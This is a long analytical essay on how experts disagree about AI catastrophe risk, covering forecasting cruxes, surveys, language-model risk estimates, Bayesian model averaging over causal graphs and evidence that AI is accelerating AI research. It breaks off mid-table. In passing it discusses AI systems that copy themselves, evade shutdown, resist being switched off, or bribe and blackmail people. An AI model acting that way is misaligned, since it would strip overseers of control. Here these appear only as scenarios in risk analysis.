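A crux is a question whose answer would change the views of the people who disagree. Rosenberg and colleagues weighted each change by how likely it was, so a question about a dramatic event can be a weak crux if the event is improbable. If AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030, the median sceptic would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1.3%, but that sceptic gave such events a probability of only 0.25%.

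Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas. The organisers turned 33 of them into questions for quick forecasts of about ten minutes, and asked for about an hour's work on four. For each question, participants gave the probability that the event would happen and the risk of catastrophe if it did. The organisers then calculated the risk if it didn't.

To score a question for one person, take their current estimate of the risk, p, and the probability they give the event, q. Call their estimate p₁ if the event happens and p₀ if it doesn't. The size of a change from p to a new estimate r is

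D(r, p) = r log(r/p) + (1 − r) log((1 − r)/(1 − p))

and the question's value of information is

VOI = q × D(p₁, p) + (1 − q) × D(p₀, p)

The logarithms give changes among very small probabilities more weight than plain subtraction would. The best possible question would reveal whether the catastrophe happens, and its value is −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), where p is the current estimate of the risk. Dividing a question's value by that figure gives its percentage of the maximum. In the researchers' example, Alice puts the risk at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will show it can copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. She would raise her estimate to 28% if that happened and lower it to 15.7% if it didn't. With base-10 logarithms, the question is worth 0.0045 out of a possible 0.217, or about 2%. Questions that ranked high with the concerned group had similar scores.

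The answer to a question may inform two people without bringing their views closer together, so the researchers also compared participants in pairs, one from each side. The best crux on this measure was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. The forecasts for the median pair (aliases Blake and Yael) were as follows:

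| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Risk if testers find the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |
| Probability that they do | 15% | 31.5% | |

The researchers used the geometric mean of the odds to combine the two probabilities in the last row into 22%. Weighting the two possible gaps by 22% and 78% gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points, one point less than now. (They report 21.48, apparently because they measured a 5.35% reduction on a logarithmic scale and then applied it to the gap in points.) By either figure, one of the best questions that 22 people found in eight weeks would be expected to close about 5% of the disagreement.

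The narrowing comes entirely from the difference between the probabilities that Blake and Yael give the finding, 15% and 31.5%. Yael's 22.9% is already the average of 30.5% and 19.4%, weighted by Yael's probability for the finding, and Blake's 0.2% is an average of the same kind. If they gave the finding the same probability, their expected gap would stay at 22.7 percentage points. Such a question can be expected to bring two people's estimates closer only if they disagree about how it will turn out. Two experts with different graphs may well make the same forecasts up to 2030, and then no question of this kind would be expected to narrow their gap much.

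The scores are also low for other reasons. Anyone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it at 1% or higher. Several surprises at once might close more of the gap, but the researchers didn't ask how people would respond to that. The conditional forecasts were also unstable. In the quick version of the question about deadly AI events, the median concerned participant put the risk at 37% if such events happened. In the hour-long version, the median was 17%, below the group's starting estimate.

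Nearly all the questions have a deadline in 2030, and by the participants' own forecasts, some of the answers will hardly change anyone's estimate of the risk. For example, the concerned group's median estimate was 20% if AI solved novel mathematical problems and about 24% if it didn't, and the sceptics' medians were 0.12% and 0.10%.

Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had resolved by mid-2025, so these results don't show which group to trust. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI.

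### Timing, priors or graphs?

Timing explains part of the gap. Over a thousand years, the two groups give similar probabilities to the severe harms in the table's last row, which include extinction, a halving of the population and widespread misery. The concerned group expects most of that harm before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over the whole period. But the groups agree about when powerful AI will arrive. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI will outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%.

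Sceptics and the concerned group disagree about what comes between powerful AI and a catastrophe. Sceptics expected robotics to lag behind, and the median sceptic saw a 20% chance that people would build powerful AI but not deploy it widely, compared with 4% for the concerned group. Some sceptics thought AI couldn't cause extinction without big advances in robotics. One concerned participant replied that AI could bribe or blackmail people into acting for it, or act through computer systems alone. In a causal graph, this is a disagreement about whether an arrow from AI to extinction bypasses robotics, so better forecasts of robotics wouldn't resolve it.

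Another explanation is that the groups started from different priors, the probabilities people hold before seeing the evidence at issue. Sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* cites a theorem by Robert Aumann: if rational people have the same priors, and it is common knowledge among them what each has concluded and that all are rational, their conclusions must be identical. Real debaters may fail any of these conditions, and the paper singles out identical priors as the most doubtful. Different priors and different graphs are compatible explanations, because someone who is unsure how AI could cause a catastrophe has prior probabilities for the graphs themselves, as well as for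 the numbers in each.

Several answers suggest that the graphs do differ. Both groups gave a 5% chance that by 2030 there would be a theoretical solution to alignment that most people who had thought about it carefully agreed should work. Such a solution would lower the concerned group's median estimate of the risk from 25% to 2%. It wouldn't change the median sceptic's estimate, as one would expect if alignment had little place in the sceptics' account of what keeps humanity safe. However, a panel chosen by the concerned side was to judge whether the solution worked, so sceptics may just have distrusted the panel. Each group's most informative question with a 2030 deadline was whether people like themselves would change their minds.

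The two groups also combined the conditions differently. One concerned participant called the sceptics' reasoning "default-success" because they list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply the probabilities. The concerned group instead multiplies the probabilities of the things that must go right for humanity to survive, which the participant called "default-failure". Carlsmith's and Soares's models differ in the same way. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' account of the concerned view left out the first point on the concerned group's own list, that survival requires many things to go right. The sceptics had understood most of the individual arguments but may have missed how the concerned group combined them.

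Members of the same camp also had structural disagreements. The organisers asked participants how they would change their estimate of the risk by 2100 if the world economy grew by more than 15% in any year before 2070. Ten would raise it, eight would lower it and four would not change it. The concerned group split six to five, with the majority expecting lower risk. Some participants thought such growth would show that people could control very powerful AI, while others thought it would show that dangerous AI was on the way.

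The question was about observing growth, not causing it, so these answers don't show that participants would draw causal arrows with opposite signs. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that most participants probably treated each event as a clue to what else had happened. The study therefore can't show which policies participants thought would help.

### Tools and agents

A survey reaches more people than a debate but collects less information from each. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning or AI safety and received 111 responses. About two-thirds of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers, most of whom had taken part in the same fellowship as Field. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale, as well as their familiarity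 with four ideas from AI safety and four from machine learning.

Field found two clusters of beliefs. People who agreed with one statement in a cluster tended to agree with the others. In the first, AI is a controllable tool: future systems won't have goals of their own, people can always turn them off, and talk of catastrophe is overstated. In the second, AI is an uncontrollable agent: advanced systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and technical researchers should worry about catastrophe. Some respondents held beliefs from both clusters, since 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that people generally overstate them.

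Views also varied with knowledge of the safety literature. One of the four ideas was scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Among respondents who knew it well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Another was instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with very different goals to pursue the same means, such as staying switched on. Only 21% knew this idea well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. (Field's abstract wrongly says that only 21% had heard of it.)

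There is only thin evidence for Field's suggestion that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. People who are already worried may also be more likely to read about safety. When Field had respondents read a short text about AI, their views changed little, whether the text was a warning about superintelligence or an ordinary news story. The adversarial collaboration is stronger evidence against the idea, because its sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and ended with almost the same views.

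The content of the two clusters suggests that they amount to different graphs. Someone who thinks AI will never have goals of its own would leave out the variable "the AI's goals" and any arrow from it. The off switch is an even better example. If instrumental convergence is real, an arrow runs from an AI's capability to its resistance to being shut down, so the switch is most likely to fail when people most need it. A respondent who had never heard of instrumental convergence may well have left that arrow out.

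But a five-point scale can't distinguish a missing arrow from a weak one. Two people could share a graph that includes "the AI resists shutdown", but if one put it at 2% and the other at 70%, they would answer like members of opposite clusters. The results also depend on the choice of statements. Field drew the nine statements from objections that AI experts had raised in earlier interviews, and none is about misuse or the slow erosion of institutions. Yet two respondents had graphs in mind that neither cluster describes. Asked for the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk, one named the belief that the risk comes from rogue AI and not from harms that accumulate slowly. Another was more worried about corporations using AI unethically.

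### 241 similar answers

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) put the same kind of question to AI systems. In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Each model also had to choose the most likely primary cause from four options: loss of control, competitive pressure, organisational failure and malicious use.

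| | 1,321 AI researchers | 241 language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 10.0% |
| Mean | 16.2% | 10.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 0% to 70% | 3.5% to 15.8% |

The researchers in the table had answered the same question in an earlier survey. The models agreed with each other far more closely than the researchers did: 88% of their answers were loss of control and 10% were competitive pressure.

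Kauk warns against treating the models' answers as independent judgments, even though they appear to agree on both the number and the cause. Language models learn from largely overlapping text, including published expert polls and much writing about rogue AI. The models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations. Developers also train their models in similar ways to give acceptable answers.

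If the errors of any two sources have a correlation of ρ, the average of n sources is only as reliable as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With an invented correlation of 0.5, the average of 241 models is about as reliable as the average of two independent ones. If the texts the models learned from overstate one route to catastrophe, adding more models trained on those texts won't correct the error. Loss of control would probably appear in these models' answers whether or not it was the main danger, so its appearance there is weak evidence that it is.

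Two of the patterns Kauk found don't look like models simply repeating published figures. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Models that reasoned for longer gave the same best guess but allowed for higher risks. Better models' estimates might reflect real knowledge of what AI can do, but these models might also have absorbed more of the literature. Kauk suggests testing whether the estimates persist in models trained without the published figures.

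Even if experts truly agreed about loss of control, they could still draw different causal graphs. In the pause example, both camps fear that developers will build systems nobody can control, and both would choose that answer from Kauk's list, but they disagree about whether a pause makes that outcome more or less likely.

Agreement among people also counts for less when they have read the same things. Many of those who worry about AI risk have read the same few authors, and many superforecasters have learned the same habit of starting from past frequencies. If eleven members of one camp agree on a causal graph, that is weaker evidence for it than if eleven people had reached it independently.

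### Asking for the arrows

Researchers could learn more about structure by asking survey respondents for the risk if a regulator imposes a pause regardless of the state of the technology, as well as the usual risk if a pause happens. In the first invented example of a pause, the answers would be 4% and 8.7%, and researchers could tell from the difference that the respondent believed pauses and catastrophes had a common cause. Analysts can also work from what people have already said. *Why They Disagree* sorts the premises of arguments about AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. Analysts would still have to work out how the causal claims fit together in a graph.

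A group can also draw the graph. In *Causal knowledge engineering*, Mascaro, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe doing this for COVID-19 between March and July 2020, when there was little reliable data and the experts' understanding changed from week to week. Modellers ran online workshops with medical experts and checked what they heard against the literature. They kept a dictionary of variables so that everyone used terms the same way, and gave each variable explicit states, such as present or absent. They then drew the arrows and added rough, qualitative strengths instead of exact probabilities.

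Those strengths made it possible to run the graph as a Bayesian network. The modellers could show the experts what their arrows implied, and the experts could object if the result made no medical sense. This also revealed links that nobody had mentioned. If one expert says that infection can put the virus into the blood, and another says that virus in the blood can injure organs directly, their claims together imply a path from infection to injury. After each round, the modellers revised the graph and went back to the experts.

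The group produced networks for testing and diagnosis, the early course of infection, and the complications of severe disease. The collection can include networks that contradict each other, so the experts don't have to agree on one graph. Mascaro and colleagues now consider the method good practice for many problems, though not all. Their evidence is a case study, which shows that a group can produce usable graphs quickly. But it doesn't include a comparison with graphs that experts drew by other means, so it doesn't show that the method's graphs are more accurate.

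The two camps in the AI pause debate could each build a network this way and compare the two arrow by arrow, though they would probably find it harder than the doctors did. The virus was new, but the modellers could draw on established knowledge of the body, such as how blood clots form in the lungs. They also expected hospital data to correct their early guesses. People who study AI catastrophe have less established knowledge to draw on, and they can't wait for data on the outcome itself.

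## Averaging over rival graphs: the probability theory

Developers who can't tell which of two causal graphs is right, and can't wait for a catastrophe to find out, can still compute a single probability from both. They work out the answer under each graph, weight it by the probability that the graph is correct, and add the results. This is Bayesian model averaging:

P(outcome | data) = Σ P(outcome | G, data) × P(G | data), summed over all the graphs G

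The method averages the graphs' answers, not the graphs themselves. For a policy question, each answer has to be the risk if someone imposes the policy, so the developers must cut the arrows that lead into "pause" in every graph before averaging.

In the pause example, let w be the weight on graph A and 1 − w the weight on graph B. A pause carries a risk of 4% under A and 16% under B, so its average risk is 16 − 12w percent. The risk is 10% for continuing and 8% for the emergency response, whatever w is. A pause therefore beats continuing if w is above one half, and beats the emergency response if w is above two thirds. To choose the option with the lowest average risk, the developers only need to know whether w is above two thirds.

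### Updating the weights

Suppose they start with equal weights. One careful company then pauses for six months, and its less careful rivals fail to overtake it. Under graph A this had a probability of 0.8, and under graph B it had a probability of 0.2. Bayes' theorem gives the new weight on A:

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

| Averaged risk | Equal weights | After the observation |
|---|---|---|
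| Continue as now | 10% | 10% |
| Pause | 10% | 6.4% |
| Build emergency response instead | 8% | 8% |

The best option is now a pause instead of the emergency response, but the averaged risk of the present course hasn't changed. The best option also depends on the starting weights. Someone who began with a 10% weight on graph A would now give it 31%, put the risk of a pause at about 12%, and still choose the emergency response.

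This calculation treats the probabilities inside each graph as known. Usually they are uncertain as well, so the modeller has to average over them:

P(data | G) = ∫ P(data | θ, G) × P(θ | G) dθ

Here θ stands for all the numbers in the graph, and P(θ | G) is how plausible each setting of them was before the data came in. The result is the marginal likelihood. *Bayesian structure learning using dynamic programming and MCMC* (Eaton and Murphy, 2012) computes it exactly for graphs with a table of probabilities for each variable, where it is a product of one factor per variable.

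The marginal likelihood averages the probability of the data over all the parameter settings a graph allows, including those that fit poorly, and this penalises needless arrows. In an invented example, ten of 20 AI companies submit to outside audits. One graph has no arrow from audits to safety incidents, so all 20 companies share one incident rate. The other graph includes that arrow, so audited and unaudited companies have separate rates. Before the data are seen, every rate from 0% to 100% is equally plausible. Four of the audited companies and six of the unaudited ones then have an incident.

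If the rates are chosen after seeing the results, the graph with the arrow fits better. Rates of 40% and 60% make the results 1.5 times as probable as a single rate of 50% does. But the graph with the arrow also allowed for pairs such as 90% and 10%, which make the results extremely unlikely and lower its average. Its marginal likelihood is lower than the simpler graph's by a factor of 1.4, so from equal weights the simpler graph rises to 58%. If the incidents had been two and eight, the graph with the arrow would have risen to 94%.

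The penalty depends on what the modeller assumed about the numbers. If the modeller who drew the arrow had ruled out in advance that audits could make incidents more frequent, the weight on the arrow with the original four and six incidents would be 54% instead of 42%. With only 20 companies, a fairly innocent assumption is enough to change which graph gets more weight.

### Uncertainty within graphs and between them

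Averaging also shows how much of the uncertainty comes from the structure. If R is the risk, its total variance splits into two parts:

Var(R) = (average variance of R within each graph) + (variance between the graphs' averages)

Suppose that the risk of a pause is 4% under graph A, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and 16% under graph B, with a standard deviation of 3. If the graphs have equal weight, the variance within them is (2² + 3²)/2 = 6.5. Each graph's average is 6 points from the overall average of 10%, so the variance between them is 6² = 36. About 85% of the total variance is therefore structural. Perfect studies of every number in both graphs would remove only the other 15%.

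After the company's pause moved the weight on graph A to 0.8, the two parts would be 5 and 23. The total would be about a third lower, but four fifths of it would still be structural. For the present course the structural part is zero, because the risk is 10% under both graphs. The split therefore has to be calculated separately for each option, and a small structural part for one option is little evidence that it is small for the others. The structural part also counts only differences between the graphs on the list.

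### More graphs than anyone can list

Two variables can be joined by an arrow in either direction or left unconnected, which gives three possible graphs. Eaton and Murphy count 25 graphs on three variables, 543 on four and 29,281 on five. Six variables, the number of premises in Carlsmith's argument, allow about 3.8 million graphs, and ten allow about 4 × 10¹⁸.

This is less of an obstacle for computers, because many graphs share pieces that a program can calculate once and reuse. Eaton and Murphy could compute the exact probability of every arrow among 20 variables in six minutes on an ordinary laptop. But this shortcut works only with certain starting weights, and it can't give the probability that one variable affects another through a chain of others. That probability is needed to assess whether a pause leads to catastrophe by any route. Eaton and Murphy therefore used the shortcut to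 propose plausible graphs, accepted or rejected each one according to its probability, and averaged over the resulting sample. In a test with 20 variables, they identified which variables were linked almost without error.

They used 10,000 simulated records for this. Another of their tests used about 200 real cases of heart disease and six yes-or-no variables. Analysts of AI catastrophe have no cases, so they usually average over a handful of graphs from experts. This gives every other graph a weight of zero, which no later evidence can raise.

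### Weights without catastrophes

With so little data, people's final weights on the graphs depend largely on their starting weights. Suppose one graph implies a 0.1% risk of catastrophe each year and another implies 1%. Someone who starts with equal weights would put 50.7% on the safer graph after three years without a catastrophe, and would need about 120 such years to reach 75%. Touzet and colleagues attribute uncertainty about AI risk partly to the lack of historical data and partly to developers' inability to explain how their own systems work. Experts therefore can't easily use engineering knowledge in place of the missing data.

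Even with unlimited data, the starting weights can determine the final ones. The shortcut that Eaton and Murphy used gives more starting weight to graphs whose variables can be listed in more orders with causes before effects. The graph X ← Y → Z has two such orders (Y, X, Z and Y, Z, X), whereas X → Y → Z has one. In the simplest version of the method, the first graph therefore starts with twice the weight of the second. These two graphs and Z → Y → X all fit any set of observations equally well, so however much data arrives, their weights settle at 50%, 25% and 25%.

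An intervention on X would change Z only in the graph X → Y → Z. The probability of that effect is therefore 25%, but it would have been one third if the three graphs had started with equal prior probabilities. Eaton and Murphy warn that a modeller can predict arrows that are artefacts of a prior "merely chosen for technical convenience".

Experiments could separate the three, and experts could too, though less reliably. *Causal Preference Elicitation* (Bonilla, Zhao and Steinberg, 2026) treats an expert's answers as fallible evidence about the graph. The method starts with a sample of weighted candidate graphs. The expert says whether one pair of variables has an arrow one way, an arrow the other way, or no arrow. The method then multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability that the expert would give that answer if the candidate were correct. In this model, an expert is more likely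 to notice a strong arrow than a weak one, and two other parameters set how reliably the expert notices arrows and gets their direction right.

The program next asks about the pair expected to yield the most information. This avoids wasting the expert's time on pairs where the candidate graphs agree or where the answer would be close to a guess. In tests on simulated graphs, protein signalling and human genes, the weights concentrated around the true graph faster than when the program chose its questions at random. The method can also start from weak opinions and no data, which is the position of anyone modelling AI catastrophe.

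The update assumes the experts' answers are independent given the graph. Suppose graph B has an arrow from pausing to losing the lead, graph A doesn't, and each expert is right 80% of the time. One expert who affirms the arrow moves the weight on B from 50% to 80%. Five who affirm it independently move it to 99.9%. If all five took the idea from the same essay, their answers are little more evidence than one expert's, and the weight on B should still be near 80%.

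### Counting the same model twice

Models can be copies of each other, just as experts can. Suppose someone adds two graphs to the pause example, each of them graph A with a trivial extra variable. If all four graphs get equal weight, A and its copies have 75% of the weight. The averaged risk of a pause falls from 10% to 7%, and a pause now looks better than the emergency response, although nobody has learned anything about AI.

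Averaging the published models of AI risk would create a similar problem. Bates found eleven models with a probability for every step, and ten of them were reviews that put new numbers into Carlsmith's chain. If we added one model in the style of Soares and weighted all twelve equally, Carlsmith's structure would get 92% of the weight. Later data wouldn't correct for the duplication, because copies of a graph make the same predictions and so gain or lose weight together. Climate scientists have the same problem with models that share code.

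The usual fix is to divide the weight among families of models first, then among the models in each family. If A and its two copies form one family and B another, the averaged risk of a pause goes back to 10%. But somebody has to decide what counts as a family. A modeller could put Carlsmith's chain and Bates's race in one family because both contain the same six steps, or in separate families because only one includes time.

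### When every graph is wrong

All of this assumes that one of the graphs on the list is correct. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg dealt with the possibility that none is in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), which was partly about the safety of the Large Hadron Collider. If X is the disaster and S means that the argument about its probability is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | S) × P(S) + P(X | not S) × P(not S)

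Suppose a careful argument puts a risk at one in a billion, but one in a thousand such arguments contains a serious flaw. If the risk would be one in a thousand were this argument flawed, the total risk is about one in a million. Nearly all of that total comes from the possibility of a flaw, so improving the original calculation would hardly change it.

For a larger risk, the correction can raise or lower the estimate. We can treat Carlsmith's 5% as a complete estimate and assume a 30% chance that the argument is flawed. The total then rises to 9.5% if the risk given a flaw is 20%, and falls to 3.8% if that risk is 1%. The formula doesn't supply the risk given a flaw, P(X | not S), which has to come from somewhere other than the argument in question.

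The possibility that neither graph is right can also change which option looks best. The emergency response has a risk of 8% under both graphs. Suppose there is a 20% chance that both are wrong and that the correct graph has an arrow nobody drew, because companies that trust the emergency response take more chances. If the risk were 20% in that case, the average risk for the emergency response would be 10.4%, which is slightly worse than continuing if the risk of continuing is still 10%.

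Bayesian averaging can make a question look nearly settled even when the right model is missing, because it can put almost all the weight on one wrong model. Suppose that when a company pauses, rivals overtake it exactly half the time. One model puts the frequency at 40% and the other at 65%. After 200 pauses, with rivals overtaking in 100 of them, averaging gives the first model a weight of 99.5% because it is less inaccurate. The resulting forecast is 40.1%, about ten points too low.

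Stacking avoids this particular failure. Yuling Yao, Aki Vehtari and colleagues adapted it for Bayesian models in *Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions* (2018). Instead of asking how likely each model is to be true, stacking looks for the mixture that predicts best. The modeller leaves out one case at a time, has every model predict it from the others, and chooses the weights that maximise

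Σᵢ log( Σₖ wₖ × P(caseᵢ | the other cases, model k) )

In the example, the best mixture gives 60% of the weight to the first model and 40% to the second, so it forecasts 50%, which is correct. Stacking also prevents duplicate models from changing the forecast, because a copy can only share the original's weight.

But stacking scores models on held-out cases, and there have been no AI catastrophes to hold out, so the sum has no terms. Analysts could stack models on more frequent events, such as safety incidents or delays in releasing AI models, but the mixture that predicts those best may be a poor guide to extinction. A model that predicts observations well can also be wrong about an intervention. X → Y → Z and its two equivalents would score the same in every held-out case, even though they imply different effects of intervening. For AI catastrophe, I expect stacking to be useful mainly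 for checking the early links of a graph.

### Weights in practice

People who average over models of AI have mostly set the weights by judgment. The Modelling Transformative AI Risk project built an interactive version of Carlsmith's model in which users enter their own probabilities for the six premises. Users also rate some "outside view" arguments, which are based on how similar claims have fared rather than on the premises. For example, the comparison of AI to a second intelligent species is a reason to expect danger, while the poor record of past predictions of catastrophe is a reason to doubt it. The outside view has a fixed weight of 1, and users choose the weight for Carlsmith's model, so a weight of 3 makes it count three times as much.

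If the detailed model gives 5% and the outside view gives 20%, weights of 3 to 1 produce 8.75% and equal weights produce 12.5%. Participants in a workshop on the model suggested equal weights, which would give the outside view more influence than the default, but they did not base this choice on data. The builders also wanted to include a model in which survival requires several things to go right, but they had only Carlsmith's model, so the weights reflected disagreement about the outside view but not the dispute between Carlsmith and Soares.

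In an older example, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on AI timelines, Cotra weighted six hypotheses about how much computation it would take to train an AI system that could transform the economy. Three of them (65% together) started from the size of the human brain and differed in the length of the tasks the system had to learn from. The others started from the computation in a human lifetime (5%), the information in the genome (10%) and the computation in all of evolution (10%). Cotra left the remaining 10% for the possibility that none of the six was right.

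Because Cotra chose the weights directly, the three similar hypotheses didn't gain extra weight from being listed separately. Assigning the 10% was honest, but a hypothesis with no content can't produce a date, so a forecaster has to decide separately what it implies. The median was around 2050. Two years later Cotra moved it to about 2040, partly because the hypotheses that required less computation now seemed more plausible.

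### Does AI speed up AI research?

Nobody can measure the rate of AI catastrophes, but companies can measure how fast their models improve. The arrow from AI capability to the speed of AI research is therefore a fair test of whether evidence can reweight graphs. Progress depends on people, money and computing power in either case, but in graphs with the arrow, each generation of AI also helps to build the next.

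Companies' reports about their own progress can be hard to interpret. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), at the end of November 2026 Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. That term covers AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug successor systems. Suppose another laboratory also used AI for much of its research but found its models improving no faster than before.

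Steady progress wouldn't rule out the arrow. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that each new improvement takes more work to find than the last, so research effort has to keep growing to hold progress steady. If AI supplied some of that growth, the arrow would be real, but the models would still improve at their old rate. A steady rate would be evidence against a strong arrow, but only weak evidence that there is no arrow. Kavukcuoglu's statement is also weak evidence for the arrow, since a company that sells AI has commercial reasons to credit it.

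The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, one of Google DeepMind's rivals, where METR staff spent eleven weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's capability index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, and thought other causes had probably played a part in late 2025.

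The figure depends on how one analyses the benchmarks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica 2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different analysis choices, and 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations for the difference that including those models makes. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If 80% of the increase is attributed to AI, then AI alone would have raised the rate to between 1.08 and 2.5 times the old one. The low end is hard to distinguish from the result expected under a graph with no arrow.

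Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to update on METR's judgment more than on the data. Future measurements may not be easier to interpret, because Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

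Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, tested the AI Futures Project's quantitative model against METR's estimate. They took the estimate to imply that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. They kept only the simulated histories that matched the new figure. In those, the median arrival date for AI that could replace a company's best human researchers was February 2027. The date was later when the histories also had to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May.

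Discarding the runs that don't fit is Bayesian updating within one model, but it leaves open whether the model itself deserves less weight. Suppose a forecaster gave the model 90% beforehand and gave the other 10% to a rival that had put the chance of such a speed-up at 40%. Because the first model had put that chance at only 4%, its weight would fall to 47%. Lifland and colleagues asked why their model had been wrong and considered changes to both its numbers and its structure, but reached no strong conclusion. They also used simpler methods that don't rely on the full model. Most of these gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, later than the filtered model's.

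Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had already changed part of the structure that summer, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). They had previously used the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete to estimate when it would automate coding. They disagreed with others about how that trend should continue, and weren't sure that any task length corresponded to full automation. They added two alternatives, the speed-up that programmers get from AI and the revenue of AI companies, and preferred the first.

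Even people who accept both METR's estimate and the arrow need a rule for combining causes. Cotra divides progress into better methods and more computing power for training. If computing power grows as before, all the extra progress has to come from better methods, so to double the pace of overall progress, methods have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up, Cotra uses 2 to 3 times. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If that matters as much as their labour, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in methods, or 4 to 9 times. Since improvements keep getting harder to find, Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 times, close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff informally report.

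The squaring comes from the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally. If labour accounted for only a third, the exponent would be three instead of two, giving a figure of 8 to 27 times. If experiments were a strict bottleneck, no amount of extra labour could have doubled progress. METR's estimate therefore counts against that version of the graph, provided METR is right to attribute the increase to AI.

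Suppose someone starts with even odds on a strong arrow. They think METR's finding is three times as likely if the arrow is strong as if it is not, and Kavukcuoglu's statement one and a half times as likely. The odds become 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 to 1, which gives the strong arrow a weight of 82%. If they trusted METR's finding half as much and used 1.5 instead of 3, the weight would be only 69%. A report of steady progress from another laboratory, if they thought it half as likely under a strong arrow, would then lower the weight to 53%. These ratios are themselves judgments, since neither graph gives a probability for what a laboratory's chief will say in an interview. The person should also not count Cotra's essay and the AI Futures Project's forecast as further evidence of a speed-up, because both rest mainly on METR's report.

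Some decisions already depend on this arrow. Cotra describes a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI must plausibly be the cause. Anthropic has said it may meet the threshold soon, while Cotra thinks it already has.

The arrow is less useful for deciding whether careful developers should pause. If AI speeds up research, a small lead can grow quickly, so a company that pauses alone may lose more, as in graph B. But there is also less time to finish safety work before the most capable systems arrive, which strengthens the case for a pause in graph A. Lifland and colleagues draw the second conclusion and call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Someone who was 99% sure of the arrow could still give A and B equal weight.

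## Whether experts' graphs can be merged into one: the formal results

Bayesian model averaging keeps the rival graphs separate and combines only their results. A panel of experts might prefer one shared graph, which they could use to test any policy and to debate one arrow at a time. The simplest way to try to build one is to ignore the arrows and average the experts' probabilities.

### Averaging probabilities loses independence

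Linear pooling gives each expert a weight and takes the weighted average of their probabilities for each event:

P(event) = w₁ × P₁(event) + … + wₙ × Pₙ(event), where the weights add up to 1

Linear pooling takes a weighted average of the experts' probabilities. The arithmetic is the same as in Bayesian model averaging, but the weights usually reflect trust in the experts. *Aggregating Causal Judgments* (Bradley, Dietrich and List, 2014) explains that linear pooling is the only method that meets two conditions: the group's probability for an event depends only on the experts' probabilities for that event, and it is zero if every expert's probability is zero.

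Wagner (2014), in *Arithmetic Probability Pooling*, proves this for cases with at least three possible outcomes. Suppose each expert moves all their probability for the first outcome to the second. By the zero condition, the first outcome's pooled probability is now zero. The third outcome's pooled probability hasn't changed, because no expert's probability for it has, so the second outcome must have gained exactly what the first lost. A rule that always adds up in this way has to be a weighted average, with the same weights for every outcome.

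The first condition is stronger than it looks. The weights are fixed, so a specialist in cyberattacks has as much influence on the group's forecast of Chinese politics as on its forecast of cyberattacks. Wagner also points out that people use only a limited set of probabilities. If the experts and the group must all use multiples of 5%, for instance, the only rule that meets both conditions is to copy one expert.

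Linear pooling also has trouble with causal graphs. Suppose two experts agree that unsafe deployment and failed oversight are independent, but disagree about how likely each is:

| | Unsafe deployment | Failed oversight | Both |
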